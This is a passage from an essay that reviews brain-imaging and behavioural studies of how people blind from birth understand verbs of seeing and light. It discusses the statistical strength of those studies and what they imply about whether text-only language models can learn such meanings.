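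The same region could also hold different information in the two groups. In blind people it might hold what others say about lights, and in sighted people what lights look like. Hauptman and colleagues accept that their data can't exclude this, but see no evidence for it. They also looked for signs that sighted people were picturing the lights. Light verbs did not activate early visual areas more in sighted people than in blind people, and in sighted people no kind of spoken word raised activity there above its resting level. If sighted people can rate "sparkle" against "glow" without calling up images, blind people are not missing much when they rate the same verbs.

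Object colours seem to work differently. When sighted people judge the colour of a named object, they use some visual areas in addition to the regions that blind people also use. This fits the behavioural results, in which blind and sighted people disagree most about object colours. To explain both findings, Hauptman and colleagues consider an older proposal that a concept has two parts, an abstract core and a procedure for recognising examples. Blind and sighted people would share the core of "sparkle", but only sighted people would have a way to recognise a sparkle by looking. This is the same as the distinction between knowing how a word relates to other words and being able to pick out what it describes.

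Another brain study suggests that blind people represent purely visual things differently from both abstract ideas and things they can feel or hear. Campbell and colleagues describe work by Ella Striem-Amit's group in which blind adults' brain responses to words such as "rainbow" differed both from their responses to abstract words such as "freedom" and from their responses to words such as "rain", which they can feel and hear.

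### Stories about seeing and hearing

Understanding "see" also involves understanding what other people learn by seeing. Some theories hold that people do this by imagining themselves in the other person's place. Blind people could then at best imagine a substitute, such as hearing or feeling the thing. *Thinking about seeing* (Koster-Hale, Bedny and Saxe, 2014) tested this by scanning the brains of 13 sighted people and nine people blind from birth as they listened to short stories. In some stories, a character learned something by sight, for example from a friend's worried face. In others, the character learned it by hearing, for example from the friend's worried voice. After each story, the participants judged how good or bad the character felt.

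The researchers focused on regions that are active when people think about other people's thoughts. They correlated the pattern of activity for half of the stories about seeing with the pattern for the other half, then with the pattern for stories about hearing. They did the same for the hearing stories. If activity in a region depends on how the character found something out, its patterns should be more similar for two sets of stories of the same kind than for seeing and hearing stories.

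| Right temporo-parietal junction | Same kind of story | Different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Sighted | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Blind | 0.80 | 0.73 |

(The figures are correlations, converted back from Fisher's z.) The gap was about the same in both groups. If blind people understood seeing as a sort of hearing, their patterns for the two kinds of story should have been more alike than sighted people's were.

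The evidence is modest. The p-values for the separate groups, 0.03 and 0.04, come from one-sided tests in one of five regions. The evidence is stronger with the groups combined (p = 0.01), but in the matching region on the left, only the sighted group showed the effect. *Social cognition in the blind brain* pools the results of earlier scanning studies, and its conjunction analysis found no region that was reliably active in both blind and sighted people when they thought about others. This is weak evidence that no such region exists, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on a single small experiment.

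Even if the result holds, the task required very little knowledge of sight. Nothing in the stories depended on how well one can recognise a face in the dark, and a text-only model could easily sort them into stories about seeing and stories about hearing. Koster-Hale and colleagues point this out. When Musz, Silverman and Bedny later asked about such details, blind people's answers depended more on how long someone looked, and sighted people's more on the distance. One might expect this if blind people draw a little on their other senses, since touching something for longer tells a person more about it, but touch doesn't work at a distance.

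Koster-Hale and colleagues propose that blind people learn about sight partly from other people's testimony. They point out that sighted people have some experience of not seeing, whenever they shut their eyes or the lights go out, yet most know almost nothing about how blind people cook, dress or find their way. Few sighted people have a blind acquaintance to tell them, while blind people hear about seeing every day. Similarly, deaf children whose parents don't sign can see but have little access to conversation, and they are late to understand what other people know and believe.

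Testimony takes time to work, however. Blind children are one to two years behind blindfolded sighted children on tests of understanding other minds, and catch up in adolescence. During those years they can ask questions, and people react to their mistakes. Learners from written text lack this interaction, a disadvantage separate from their lack of touch and hearing.

### Hands behind the back

The most direct evidence that blind people connect seeing with their hands comes from the posture experiment by Dutriaux and Bottini. Participants memorised phrases such as "to take a guitar" and "to see a guitar" with their hands on the table or behind their backs. After each list they compared the pitch of tones for about a minute, then heard each verb again and tried to recall its object. Holding the hands behind the back seems to reduce activity in the brain's movement system, so it should make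 phrases about seeing harder to remember for anyone who understands "see" partly as exploring by hand.

For phrases about actions, both groups recalled the object better with their hands in front of them than behind their backs, as expected. The odds of recall were 1.81 times as high for blind people and 1.55 times as high for sighted people. For phrases about seeing, hand position had no reliable effect on sighted people's recall. In blind people it had a large effect in the opposite of the expected direction, with the odds of recall about 1.9 times as high when their hands were behind their backs.

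Dutriaux and Bottini suggest two explanations. One is that blind people think of much the same hand movements for "see", "observe" and "admire", so they confuse the phrases in memory, and the posture reduces the confusion. This would also explain why blind people remembered action and control phrases better than sighted people did, but not phrases about seeing. The other is that blind people take a phrase about seeing to be about a sighted person and must first set aside their own hand-based reading, and the posture makes this easier. Kelli made a similar distinction at three, when she explored a table with her hands if told to look at it but held things up for her mother to see.

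Both explanations came after the result, and the statistics behind them are fragile. The whole argument requires posture to have affected the two groups differently depending on the type of phrase, and the test of this only just reached significance (6.00, against a threshold of 5.99). The narrower comparison for phrases about seeing is stronger (p = 0.003). As evidence that one mechanism produces both effects, the researchers report that blind people with a larger effect for action phrases tended to have a larger opposite effect for phrases about seeing (r = −0.34, p = 0.047). With 25 people, that correlation gives p = 0.047 only in a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives about 0.10.

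Competition within the lists might also explain the correlation. Each list mixed the types of phrase, so people who remembered more of the actions may have had less room in memory for the rest. But if so, phrases with control verbs should have benefited from the posture as well, and the posture made no difference to them.

Even if the effect is real and Dutriaux and Bottini have explained it correctly, their account gives little support to the idea that blind people learned what visual verbs mean through touch. In the first explanation, the hand's involvement makes "see", "observe" and "admire" more alike, so it can't teach a blind person how they differ. In the second, a blind person understands the phrase by setting that involvement aside.

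### More touch, but no less vision

Touch affects what blind people associate with objects. In *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations*, 17 early-blind and 17 sighted Dutch speakers rated 100 nouns from 0 to 5 for how much people experience the thing each noun names through each sense. The researchers expected blind people to give lower ratings for vision and higher ones for touch, hearing and smell.

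Only the ratings for touch came out as expected. Blind people gave touch an average rating of 3.35, against 2.74 for sighted people. The difference appeared for food, musical instruments, fabrics and things with a strong smell, but not for animals, presumably because few people in either group have handled animals such as alligators or storks. For vision, blind people's average was 4.09 and sighted people's was 4.36, which is not a significant difference. Blind people's ratings for hearing and smell were not higher overall.

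The two groups' vision ratings are less similar than the averages suggest. They correlated at 0.55, the lowest of the six senses, while the touch ratings correlated at 0.93. Blind people rated perfume and deodorant as much less visual than sighted people did, perhaps because they don't know what the bottles look like, and rated satin as more visual. Blind people knew that sight matters a great deal for most objects, but were less sure which ones it matters most for.

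The question was about people in general, so a blind rater could answer the part about vision from what others say and the part about touch from her own experience. Blind raters probably did this, adding touch to their visual knowledge without replacing it. However, all the words were nouns, and a person can hold satin but not a glimmer. The study therefore shows that blind people use touch where it is available, but not what they do where it isn't.

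*Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports a similar limit. When blind and sighted people used silent gestures to convey words, blind people gestured less often for animals and for objects too big to handle, but not for things like bananas, which both groups might mime peeling. Blind people also listed fewer perceptual features for animals. Their own senses gave them details about things they could handle, but left gaps in what they knew about other things.

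### Which features another sense could supply

Several features of visual verbs, including duration, secrecy and direction, are not specific to vision. A blind person has touched things briefly and at length, so she needs to learn only that "peek" means a short look and "stare" a long one. She has probably tried to find something out without being noticed, which gives her experience of secrecy. Hearing teaches her about direction, because voices come from particular places and people turn towards them.

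For these features, blind speakers' success is poor evidence about a model without senses, because the speakers started with something the model lacks. Results from the models themselves are more useful and fairly encouraging. GloVe's vectors predicted ratings of verbs of seeing better than ratings of any other class of verbs. GPT-3.5, which OpenAI pretrained only on text, gave answers close to people's about what someone would notice at a glance or in a longer look.

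Hearing can also mislead a blind child about sight, because sounds travel around corners and through closed doors and sight doesn't. A child who understood seeing as a kind of hearing would expect her mother to see a toy behind the child's back. At three, Kelli knew that her mother couldn't, and she had to learn this from how her mother reacted or what her mother said.

Light verbs are the more interesting case, because their two main dimensions exist in sound:

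| | Steady | On and off |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | blaze, roar | flash, clatter |
| Faint | glow, hum | twinkle, tick |

Suppose a blind learner knows how the four sounds differ and has to work out where the four light verbs belong. Four verbs can be put into four places in 24 ways, but knowing how similar the verbs are to one another rules some of these out. If the similarities form a square, as in the earlier example with invented distances, eight arrangements remain, because a square can be turned and flipped in eight ways without changing any distance. If someone then tells her that a blaze is strong and steady, two remain, which differ only in that "flash" and "glow" are swapped. Learning that a glow is faint tells her which of the two is right.

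Language can therefore give her the similarities and the two facts she needs. Hearing gives her the grid, because she knows from experience what strong, faint and steady mean. A text-only model can get the same similarities and facts, but it must work out the places of "strong" and "faint" from other words. The objection is strongest here, because the blind learner has a way out of Harnad's dictionary and the model doesn't, even though neither has seen a light.

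Still, the grid accounts for only a small part of what blind speakers know about these verbs. They can't tell from hearing a hum that "glow" belongs beside it. They learned where each verb belongs from other people, and if language can teach them all of that, text could plausibly teach it to a model too, but the model would have no sense of what the scale measures.

Brightness is harder to infer from the other senses than intensity in general. Heat is a partial guide, because fires and the midday sun are both hot and bright, but fresh snow is cold and can be bright enough to hurt the eyes. Nine of the 25 blind people in the 2019 study had minimal light perception, so they may have known light from dark directly. Comparing their ratings of verbs about light with those of the other sixteen would show whether that helped.

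Glitter consists of many tiny reflections that shift when the viewer moves, so two people standing side by side see different glints from the same necklace. It has no obvious counterpart among familiar textures and sounds. A blind speaker who knows how glitter behaves must have learned it through language, and could build up the idea from things she has felt, such as smallness, number and quick change. If a text-only model also knew this, the comparison between them would be at its closest, since neither could have learned it by seeing.

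The similarity ratings barely test this knowledge. Someone can place "glitter" near "sparkle" and far from "blaze" knowing only that it describes faint, intermittent light. Asking blind people and text-only models whether a glint stays in place when the viewer steps sideways would test the part of the meaning that no sense but sight supplies.
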